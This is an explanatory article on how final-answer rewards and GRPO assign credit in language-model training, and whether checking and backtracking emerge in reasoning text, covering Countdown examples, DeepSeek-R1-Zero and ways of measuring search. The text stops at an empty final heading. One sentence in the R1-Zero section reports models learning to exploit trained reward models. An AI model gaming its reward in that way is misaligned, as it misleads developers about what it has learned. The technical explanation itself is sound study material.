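# Final-answer rewards and the emergence of search in language models' written reasoning

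## What is an outcome-only reward, and what counts as search in reasoning text?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To get an answer, a program repeatedly runs the network, draws one token from those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Models do better on hard questions when they write intermediate steps first. Researchers call the text between the question and the final answer the chain of thought, or the reasoning text.

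Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in this way. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. Often the reward depends only on the final answer. With that kind of reward, models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, came to check their work in writing, abandon failed approaches and try others. Nobody rewarded these habits directly, and researchers disagree about why they emerged.

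### Reward, value and credit

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the usual version, set out in *DéjàQ* (2026), the situation is the question plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and its only effect is to extend the text by one token. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the first reasoning token to the final answer. At the end, a program checks the answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This set-up is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

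A simple program can check the final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, describes two such programs that its developers used to score benchmarks, neither of which grades the reasoning. For grade-school word problems, the program takes the last number in the response as the answer. For competition mathematics, the program tries three ways of finding the answer, because models often didn't follow the requested format.

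*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) includes a small puzzle that can illustrate the remaining terms: use 25, 30, 3 and 4, once each, to make 32. The values in this table are made up for a model that takes a wrong turn and recovers.

| Text the model writes | Value afterwards | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (only the question so far) | 0.50 | |
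| 30 + 4 = 34, which leaves 34, 25 and 3. | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 34 − 25 = 9, and 9 × 3 = 27. Not 32. | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Starting with 34 won't work. Back to the four numbers. | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. | 0.95 | +0.50 |
| 8 × 4 = 32. | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The value of a partial solution is the probability that the current model, continuing from there, ends with a correct answer. It drops after the first line because no combination of 34, 25 and 3 makes 32, but it stays above zero because the model may still backtrack. The advantage of a step is how much better it did than expected. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines it as the expected reward after taking the action minus the value before it. With a single reward at the end and no outside events along the way, this is the change in value from one row to the next. The advantages in the table add up to 0.50,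 the final reward of 1 minus the starting value, so they divide that difference among the steps that produced it.

Credit assignment is the problem of making that division. The training algorithm isn't given the values in the middle column. It can estimate them with a second network, called a critic, or do without them. GRPO, the most widely discussed algorithm that does without them, gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, which *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes as the attempt's reward relative to the rewards of other attempts at the same question. GRPO therefore reinforces "30 + 4" as much as "30 − 25" when both appear in a successful attempt.

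An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward goes to individual steps. The distinction owes much to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of grade-school word problems. Outcome rewards also reward flawed reasoning when it reaches the right answer. One of the study's models saw only five worked examples and then learned from final-answer correctness. About a fifth of its correct answers rested on at least one wrong step, though the human raters disagreed enough to make that figure rough. To reward individual steps, the researchers had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution and used those labels to train a process reward model (PRM), a network that scores steps.

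Their definition of a major mistake covers false statements and also any step after which the solver can't reach the answer without undoing that step. "30 + 4 = 34" is correct arithmetic but still counts. The labelling rule then marks that step and everything after it as incorrect, so in the puzzle above the recovery would be labelled incorrect along with the mistake. This rule is sensible for solutions that never backtrack, but it penalizes backtracking if applied literally to attempts that do. Other process rewards define a good step differently and may not have this problem.

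### What makes a piece of reasoning a search

Textual search here means a chain of thought that contains three things: a candidate solution or partial solution, a test of it, and a decision to continue from it or return to an earlier point. The attempt at 32 contains all three. Even a long derivation contains only the first if it goes straight to the answer.

Search includes three habits that people often confuse. Verification is checking a result against what the problem requires. Backtracking is giving up the current line and restarting from an earlier point. Exploration is trying candidates that really differ. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates them by redrawing each chain of thought as a tree of partial solutions plus a record of the jumps between them. A return to an earlier point to check it counts as verification, a return to restart from it counts as backtracking,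 and the number of distinct solutions in the tree measures exploration. A model can show one habit without another. It can verify its first answer and stop, or it can backtrack and then repeat the same failed approach, which *ReJump* counts as forgetting.

In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 Mini Beta and DeepSeek-R1 had to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12. All three gave the same answer, (3 − 11/11) × 12, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. Claude reached the answer directly and stopped, Grok reached it directly and then checked it, and DeepSeek-R1 tried other combinations first.

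The test is the part of the search that a model is most likely to leave unwritten. When Gandhi and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on puzzles like the one above, it first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it just listed attempts without comment until one worked. This is still textual search on any reasonable reading, because the candidates and the returns are written out, but a count of phrases like "let's verify" would miss it.

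### Countdown and Stream of Search

These puzzles are instances of Countdown, a number game that researchers use heavily because its search space is small enough to write down. The player combines a few given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Each move replaces two numbers with one result. With four numbers there are six pairs and four operations, so there are 24 possible first moves, then 12 second moves and 4 last ones. Multiplying these gives the 1,152 paths that *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) reports for the game.

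The tree also shows why it matters which step a search returns to. Learning that 34 − 25 = 9 followed by 9 × 3 fails removes one path, while learning that 30 + 4 was the error removes all 48 paths below it. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) prove a theorem about this in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. If each of *n* steps is correct with probability at most *p*, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability at most *pⁿ*, which shrinks exponentially as problems get longer. Suppose the model can reflect on a failed attempt, name a faulty step, and make that step less likely next time. If it names the earliest faulty step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the problem and the number of options at each step. If it finds only errors in the second half of the solution, the chance of a correct first step can stay unchanged for 2^(n/2) attempts.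 The theorem describes an idealized model, but search in real models seems likely to depend on which error the model identifies too.

Researchers built the clearest example of textual search deliberately. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 12 conventional search procedures for Countdown, ran them on 500,000 problems, and printed each run as one long string. The string records the available numbers, the operation being tried, its result, a check against the target, and the move to another branch. In their sample run, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. The search finds 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12 early on, but works through four other branches before returning to write 30 − 12 = 18. About 57% of the runs reached their target.

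They then trained a 250-million-parameter language model from scratch on these strings, and a second one on clean solutions to the same problems, with no dead ends. On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.27% of problems and the second solved 25.73%, even though the first model's training data contained fewer correct solutions (285,000 versus 500,000). Training the first model further on its own correct attempts raised its accuracy by about five percentage points.

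Some of that gap reflects the number of tries, since the search model can go through many candidates in one response while the clean-solution model commits to one. Qin and colleagues controlled for this by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The clean-solution model could then make many independent attempts, which counted as a success if any was correct. The independent attempts did better on Countdown, while the written-out search did better on hard Sudoku boards. *Stream of Search* therefore shows that a model can search in text, but not that this is always the best use of the tokens. It also doesn't explain how search arises without examples, because its model learned to search by imitation.

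### What textual search is not

A longer answer may contain no search. In the 2025 study, Gandhi and colleagues trained another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on sample reasoning before reinforcement learning. Samples that contained backtracking led to large gains. With samples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, the model reached roughly 30 to 35%, about the same as with no preparation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. For this reason, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts backtracks separately from length and also compares attempts of similar length, although it identifies backtracks by keyword, which is a crude method.

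A program outside the model can also run the search. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. The model proposed next moves and rated each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible. Ordinary code kept the five best positions at each level and prompted the model to continue from them. This method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote a single chain of thought. The model wrote the candidate moves and ratings as text, but the code chose which positions to pursue. In textual search, the model has to write that choice too, and all its failed attempts remain in its context.

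Internal search is harder to identify. A network doing it compares candidate plans within its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, without writing them out. For example, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the chess engine Leela without the program that normally searches through moves. Activations on squares where future moves would land had an outsized effect on the move the network chose.

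Most of the evidence in language models is for planning, which is weaker than search. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words leading up to it. The largest model it traces, Qwen-3 14B, writes "an" because "accountant" is coming, but this is a single plan with no alternative. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to comparing alternatives when it completes a rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that found both "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began, and suppressing "rabbit" produced a line ending in "habit". Nainani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the much smaller Gemma-2-2B and found no sign of planning.

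*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how far models can get without writing out their reasoning. The task uses a graph of several equally long branches leaving one centre. Given the far end of one branch, the model must name the branch's first node, and no local clue helps. With training on the answer alone, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved branches up to five steps deep. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven. Models that learned to trace the path in their chain of thought solved twenty steps, the deepest graphs in the experiment, after only 20 training updates. The gap is large, but it is indirect evidence about search because the task involves following a path more than weighing alternatives.

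How much of a search is written out, rather than done in the model's activations, can also vary. Even the traces in *Stream of Search* don't include the estimates of how promising each position looked. When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from their Countdown training traces, the search model improved to about the level of the model trained on clean solutions, apparently by doing the missing step in its activations.

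### The two open questions

In *Kimi k1.5*, the Kimi Team (January 2025) offered a hypothesis to explain why they had trained their reasoning model without a critic. If the model could continue a partial solution with either a correct step or a mistaken one, exact values would give the mistaken step a negative advantage, like the −0.30 in the table, and training would discourage it. If the model made the mistake but recovered, a reward for the final answer would instead reinforce the whole attempt, and the model could learn trial and error. But the table also gives the decision to go back an advantage of +0.20, so it isn't obvious that exact credit would be bad for search overall.

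Did giving every token the same credit cause models to search in their reasoning text, or would they have learned to do so anyway? If developers rewarded the steps themselves, would models keep checking and retrying in the text, do it less, or do it without writing it down?

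## How does GRPO share out credit, and what does that lose?

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek later used to train R1-Zero. GRPO is a policy-gradient method. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, samples an attempt and calculates, for each token, how to change the network's parameters to make that token more likely. It then multiplies all of these changes by the reward for the whole attempt, as *ARCA* (2026) explains. GRPO does the same, but replaces the reward with a number that depends on how the model's other attempts went.

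### One update, step by step

For each question, the model writes a group of attempts. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, while R1-Zero used 16, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its training. The next step is to score each attempt. DeepSeekMath used a trained reward model for this. R1-Zero used a program that checked the answer and also gave some reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward *r* and divides by the group's standard deviation:

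Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token of attempt *i* gets the advantage Aᵢ.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the earlier puzzle (make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4) and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed one gets about −0.58. If one of the correct attempts is the one that took a wrong turn and recovered, its mistaken step, "30 + 4 = 34", gets +1.73 like the rest of the attempt. A failed attempt might begin with 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8, which leaves only a multiplication by 4, but then add the 4 to get 12. Its two good steps get −0.58, the same as the mistaken addition.

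The size of the advantages depends on how many attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the chance of this as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the probability that the model solves the question and *G* is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, that is about 10% when the model succeeds a quarter of the time and about 85% when it succeeds one time in fifty. GRPO therefore wastes hard questions most often, including any failed attempts that were right until the last line. When Agrawal and colleagues sampled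 from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every attempt failed on 45.6% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of a harder set.

One remedy is to train on questions whose predicted success rate is closest to one half. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tests this and reports that, with the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another.

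GRPO also limits how far training moves the model in two ways, the first of which is clipping. Developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, so the model has changed a little since it wrote them. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, and the token stops contributing to the update once that ratio has moved too far. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing when its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops when its probability has fallen by 20%. DeepSeek set this limit to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. At that setting the lower limit has no effect, because the ratio can't be negative, and the upper one applies only once a token's probability is 11 times what it was. DeepSeek's researchers warn that a low limit cuts off the gradient for many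 tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

The second brake is the KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. It compares the two models' probabilities for each token, and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. DeepSeekMath gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. R1-Zero used 0.001 and replaced its reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty held it back much less. The penalty still acts on groups with no reward signal. On a question that the model always fails, only the penalty changes the model, by pulling it back towards the reference.

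### What a critic would add

GRPO is a modification of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the model to estimate the value *V* after each token. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the version of PPO's advantage that is common for language models:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here sₜ is the question plus all the text before token *t*, and rₜ is the reward for that token, which is zero until the end. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage depends on what happened later in the attempt. At λ = 0, the advantage is the change in value from one token to the next. An exact critic would give the "30 + 4" step −0.30, as in the earlier table. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus V(sₜ). The same step gets 1 − 0.50 = +0.50, because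 this attempt recovered. So PPO can also reward a blunder in a successful attempt, depending on λ.

DeepSeek dropped the critic mainly because of the computing resources it requires, since it is usually about as large as the model itself. A critic is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that models that reflect and revise often contradict what they wrote earlier, which makes the final reward harder to predict from a partial response. The value of a partial response is still well defined as the average reward over everything the model might write next, but to estimate it, a critic has to account for how likely the model is to recover from each mistake. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods for training language models now learn from the rewards of completed attempts.

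### Why coarse credit is right on average

In expectation, GRPO produces the same update as an exact critic would, even though its credit looks much worse. This holds when training is on-policy, meaning that the model being updated also wrote the attempts, and when nothing else rescales the tokens' contributions to the update.

Let yₜ be the token at position *t*, and let gₜ = ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) be the parameter change that makes it more likely. An update is a weighted sum of gₜ over all the tokens. With whole-trajectory credit, the weight is R − b, where *R* is the final reward and *b* is a baseline such as the average reward on that question. With exact step-level credit, the weight is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

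The baseline makes no difference on average. Hold the preceding text fixed and average gₜ over every token the model could write next. A probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability itself, and the probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ π(y | sₜ) ∇ log π(y | sₜ) = Σ ∇π(y | sₜ) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying this by any number that depends only on the preceding text still gives zero, so subtracting *b* or V(sₜ) leaves the expected update unchanged. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation.

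Next, hold the text fixed up to and including yₜ. Now gₜ is fixed too, and the average of *R* over everything the model might write afterwards is V(sₜ₊₁), by the definition of value. Putting the two facts together:

E[(R − b) gₜ] = E[R gₜ] = E[V(sₜ₊₁) gₜ] = E[(V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) gₜ]

The left side is whole-trajectory credit and the right side is exact step-level credit.

GRPO's group mean includes the attempt's own reward, so it isn't quite a legitimate baseline. Liu and colleagues show that this is harmless, because multiplying the reward minus the group mean by *G*/(*G* − 1) gives the reward minus the mean of the other attempts, which is a legitimate baseline. With eight attempts, GRPO's expected update is seven-eighths as large as it would be with that baseline and points in the same direction.

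To see how the averaging works in the puzzle, we can use the starting value of 0.50 as the baseline and leave out the division by the standard deviation. After "30 + 4 = 34" the value was 0.20, so one in five attempts that open this way recovers. The step gets +0.50 in that attempt and −0.50 in the other four. Its average is −0.30, the same as an exact critic would give it, which is a problem for the Kimi Team's argument for training without a critic.

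The expected update makes the decision to go back more likely, even though its average weight is negative. The value after going back was 0.45, so that weight is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05. Because the possible continuations at that point share a fixed total probability, the update depends on how this weight compares with their average, which is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. Going back is 0.20 above that average.

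GRPO loses precision. In any single attempt, the weight on "30 + 4" is either +0.50 or −0.50, although its average is −0.30. Its standard deviation is 0.40, larger in size than that average. Averaging over 16 attempts with that opening would reduce the typical error to 0.10, whereas exact values would give −0.30 every time. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise identifies high variance as the drawback of using one number per trajectory. R1-Zero's attempts could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536, with all the tokens in an attempt sharing essentially one right-or-wrong result.

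Larger groups help with only part of this problem. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that as the group grows, GRPO becomes equivalent to an algorithm with access to the true value function. But the group mean estimates only the value of the question, not of the partial solutions along the way, so the credit for individual steps remains noisy.

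The equality also limits what step rewards can do. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) find that adding a model's own step-level advantages to its outcome reward can change the size of the policy gradient but not its direction. They therefore measure progress with a different model.

The equality holds only for the average direction of one update, so two training runs could still end up in different places. With noisy credit, a run may need many more attempts to learn the same thing, and the model will go on sampling the habits that happen to succeed early.

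### What breaks the equality

The best-known problem is that DeepSeekMath's formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. This factor doesn't cancel as a baseline does, because a baseline depends only on the preceding text, while an attempt's length isn't known until it is finished.

In the example with two correct attempts out of eight, a correct attempt gets about +0.0087 per token if it is 200 tokens long and about +0.0022 if it is 800, so training favors short correct attempts. A wrong attempt gets −0.0029 per token at 200 tokens and −0.0007 at 800, so training penalizes long wrong attempts less per token than short ones. Liu and colleagues call this a response-level length bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and traces much of the lengthening to training on incorrect responses.

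Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by length and by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each version. Under both, responses at first got longer as the reward rose. GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO's did not. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on benchmarks. GRPO's formula therefore causes some of the growth in reasoning length, but not all of it, since responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found division by response length in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked, even though PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

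Published versions of GRPO handle length differently, so it matters which one a study used. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no length term. If R1-Zero's code followed that formula, length bias can't explain why the model's answers grew. A third version, from the DAPO system, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in a group then counts equally, although the divisor still depends on the attempts' lengths. Length bias also doesn't explain everything about training on failures. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeats its comparison of training on correct and incorrect attempts with the unbiased version, and the performance trends stay the same.

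Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, but not how credit is divided within an attempt. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed and about 0.1 when 1% do, so in large groups the question with rare successes gets a multiplier about five times as large. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that this division makes GRPO maximize an arcsine transformation of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. This follows because, for a question with success rate *p*, the division turns the gradient ∇*p* into ∇*p*/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p*.

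Reusing attempts breaks the on-policy condition. DeepSeekMath made only one update after each round of sampling, so it kept to the condition. R1-Zero wrote 8,192 attempts at a time, which DeepSeek split into 16 batches with one update each. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since writing them. The probability ratio is meant to correct for this. A ratio computed token by token corrects for the change in each token's own probability, but not for changes in how often the model reaches that point or how often it succeeds from there. The ratio in *DeepSeek-R1* covers the whole answer, so in principle it corrects for all of these changes, except where it is clipped.

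Clipping discards different updates under GRPO than it would with exact advantages, so the average updates from the two methods no longer have to match. In a successful attempt, GRPO gives "30 + 4 = 34" a positive advantage, so clipping stops its update once its probability has risen too far. With its exact advantage of −0.30, clipping would stop the update only after the probability had fallen too far.

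An inaccurate critic also breaks the equality. Suppose the critic estimates the value after "30 + 4 = 34" at 0.60, perhaps because the arithmetic is correct, when the true value is 0.20. At λ = 0, the step gets +0.10 in every attempt, and sampling more attempts won't correct this unless the critic improves. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but not bias.

DeepSeek's comparison fits this account. On MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly matched it at λ = 1. At 0.95, a result 100 tokens later gets a weight of only 0.6%, so the credit for early tokens depends almost entirely on the critic. The comparison covers one model on one task, and DeepSeek didn't measure the critic's errors separately, but it suggests that finer credit from a poor critic can be worse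 than coarse credit.

### The process reward hidden in the group

So far the noise has averaged out over many attempts. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that some of this averaging happens within a single group. Attempts at the same question often begin with the same words. Until they diverge, they choose the same tokens after the same text, so their updates for those tokens add up.

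Suppose that five of the eight attempts open with exactly "30 + 4 = 34", and one of them recovers to reach the right answer. The other three open with "30 − 25 = 5", and one of them succeeds. GRPO pushes the first opening up by 1.73 once and down by 0.58 four times, for a total of −0.58. It pushes the second opening up once and down twice by the same amounts, for a total of +0.58. GRPO therefore favors the second opening without scoring any individual step.

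A process reward gives the same totals. Each shared opening gets the mean reward of the attempts that begin with it, which is 0.20 for "30 + 4 = 34" and 0.33 for "30 − 25 = 5". We then subtract the group mean of 0.25, divide by the standard deviation, and count the result once for each attempt that contains the opening. Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO's objective, with outcome rewards alone, always equals the objective built from these step rewards. Each step reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value, meaning an average over sampled continuations, though the only continuations used are the attempts already in the group.

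The proof assumes DAPO's way of handling length, so that shared tokens count equally in every attempt. It also assumes a single update per batch, so the probability ratios equal 1 and clipping has no effect. The theorem is an identity, so it adds no information to GRPO's update. It is trivial if the attempts share no opening text, because each hidden step reward then equals the outcome reward.

Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the hidden reward, which is that GRPO counts each opening once per attempt. It therefore sharply lowers the probability of a common opening that usually fails, even if the best attempt in the group begins with it. They built an extreme case in which GPT-2-small, an older model, had to choose left or right four times. One path earned +1, all other paths with the same first move earned −1, and the rest earned +0.7. Over the last 50 training steps, the model trained with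 GRPO never produced the best path, although it had done so earlier. Their modified version, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. With λ-GRPO, the model produced the best path about 75% of the time.

Training with an exact critic would also have made the first move less likely, since the move's value really was low for the model at that point. So the failure seems to come from policy gradients in general rather than from coarse credit. Dividing by the count also means that the update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward, which gives more weight to text that the model writes more often. λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. However, the two models had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and in one of the four settings ordinary GRPO left the model worse on average than before training.

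Shared openings are common in practice. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of six attempts, and only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap. With groups of 36, every group had some. These counts include groups where two attempts share only their first word, but the overlap grew longer as training went on.

The hidden process reward is of limited use for search because it depends on attempts sharing the same opening tokens. Once two attempts differ by a single token, they never count as shared again, even if they later reach the same position in different words. A model usually gives up on an approach well into its chain of thought, after its attempts have diverged, so the hidden process reward at that point is just the reward for the final answer.

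## What did models trained this way start to do, and does it help them?

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known model to reason this way, in September 2024. It did not release the model's chains of thought or its training method (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*), so other researchers could only speculate about how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek described how it trained R1-Zero and published some of the model's written reasoning.

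### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model trained only to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a short template to tell the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another, and gave no advice on how to reason.

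The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the tags. For programming problems, DeepSeek checked the answer by running the model's code against test cases. It avoided trained reward models here because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over the run's 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts. The run took a little over eight days on 512 GPUs, and DeepSeek puts the rental cost at $202,000.

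DeepSeek tracked its model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. On MATH, accuracy improved most on the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%. The model soon solved 90 to 95% of problems in the three easiest levels and stayed there.

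Responses got longer throughout training. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had presumably been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded with more room.

To see whether the model was writing a different kind of text, DeepSeek combined three experts' suggestions of words that signal reflection into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the training run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* interprets this as the model learning different forms of reflection at different stages.

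That may be right, but longer responses contain more of most words, so a rising count doesn't show that reflection took up a larger share of the text. The spikes in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit, so it's hard to call them purely spontaneous.

### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero's best-known passage comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for *a* > 1. The model squares the equation twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", goes back to the original equation and starts squaring again.

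The algebra up to that point is correct, so the model isn't correcting an error. But squaring an equation can add false solutions, and here it adds three, so there is good reason to be careful. The four roots of the new equation sum to zero, since it has no x³ term, but only one of them, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, solves the original. A model that continued without pausing might well have answered zero. Nothing in the excerpt indicates that R1-Zero had detected the false solutions. Its second attempt opens with the same step as the first, and DeepSeek cut the excerpt before any answer.

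The example shows a model backtracking in writing, though nobody had fine-tuned it on examples of backtracking, but it doesn't show an insight or even a correction. One hand-picked response also can't establish how common backtracking was, whether it raised accuracy, or whether the base model already did it.

Most later studies look at other models, including DeepSeek-R1, whose text is weaker evidence about what outcome rewards produce. Before its own reinforcement learning, R1 was fine-tuned on reasoning text, including some of R1-Zero's that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-sounding habits may be due in large part to that curation.

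### How researchers count search

The simplest method is to count keywords, as DeepSeek did. This overcounts because the words have other uses. A response to "evaluate this integral" will contain "evaluate" whether or not the model reflects on anything. It also undercounts, since a model can check or retry without using any of the keywords.

The results also depend on which words are counted. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses only "Wait" and "But" for English text. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, use nine words, of which only "wait" and "check" are on DeepSeek's list. They chose the nine by having GPT-5 identify expressions of doubt and seeing which words appeared in them. "Wait" appeared in 73% of cases and "maybe" in 33%, so counting "wait" alone would miss about a quarter.

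A second method is to have another language model read each response and judge whether it contains a given behaviour. The judging model can recognize a check in any wording, but the result depends heavily on how the behaviour is defined. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for conversational behaviours, such as posing a question and answering it or exploring another viewpoint. On the same problems, and after adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 21 percentage points more likely to shift viewpoint than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training. This is better evidence than a raw word count that the text differs in kind. R1 had also learned from curated text, so their experiment with a small base model is better evidence about the effect of rewards. When they trained that model on Countdown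 with a reward only for accuracy and format, conversational behaviours became more frequent.

The same kind of behaviour looks rare under a stricter definition. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) counted a shift only if the model dropped its strategy for a different one midway. They used GPT-4o as the judge, and it labelled no more than about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, as containing shifts. Its labels agreed well with human majority votes (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the method undercounts shifts by design, because they recorded "no shift" whenever a response lacked certain cue phrases or GPT-4o's judgement was uncertain.

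Judges also agree more readily on whether a behaviour occurred than on where it occurred. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied rebus puzzles, in which pictures and text layout stand for a phrase. When GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max labelled the same 50 responses, they agreed 94% of the time on whether the model had identified a conflict between its answer and the clues. They agreed less on individual revisions, with an F1 score of 77%, a measure that both missed and spurious matches lower.

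The third method maps the structure of the response. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divide the response into steps and link them with labels such as "verifies", "backtracks from" or "contradicts". Human annotators working separately agreed closely on the types of steps and the links. This is hard to do at scale. The best model the researchers tried scored an F1 of only 0.65 at finding the links, though their later check of its output gave 0.87.

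The structure of the written reasoning also doesn't have to match how the network uses it. Lee and colleagues compared their links between reasoning steps with a measure of how much hiding one step changes the model's predictions for a later one. That measure predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the steps just before it.

### Training the doubt away

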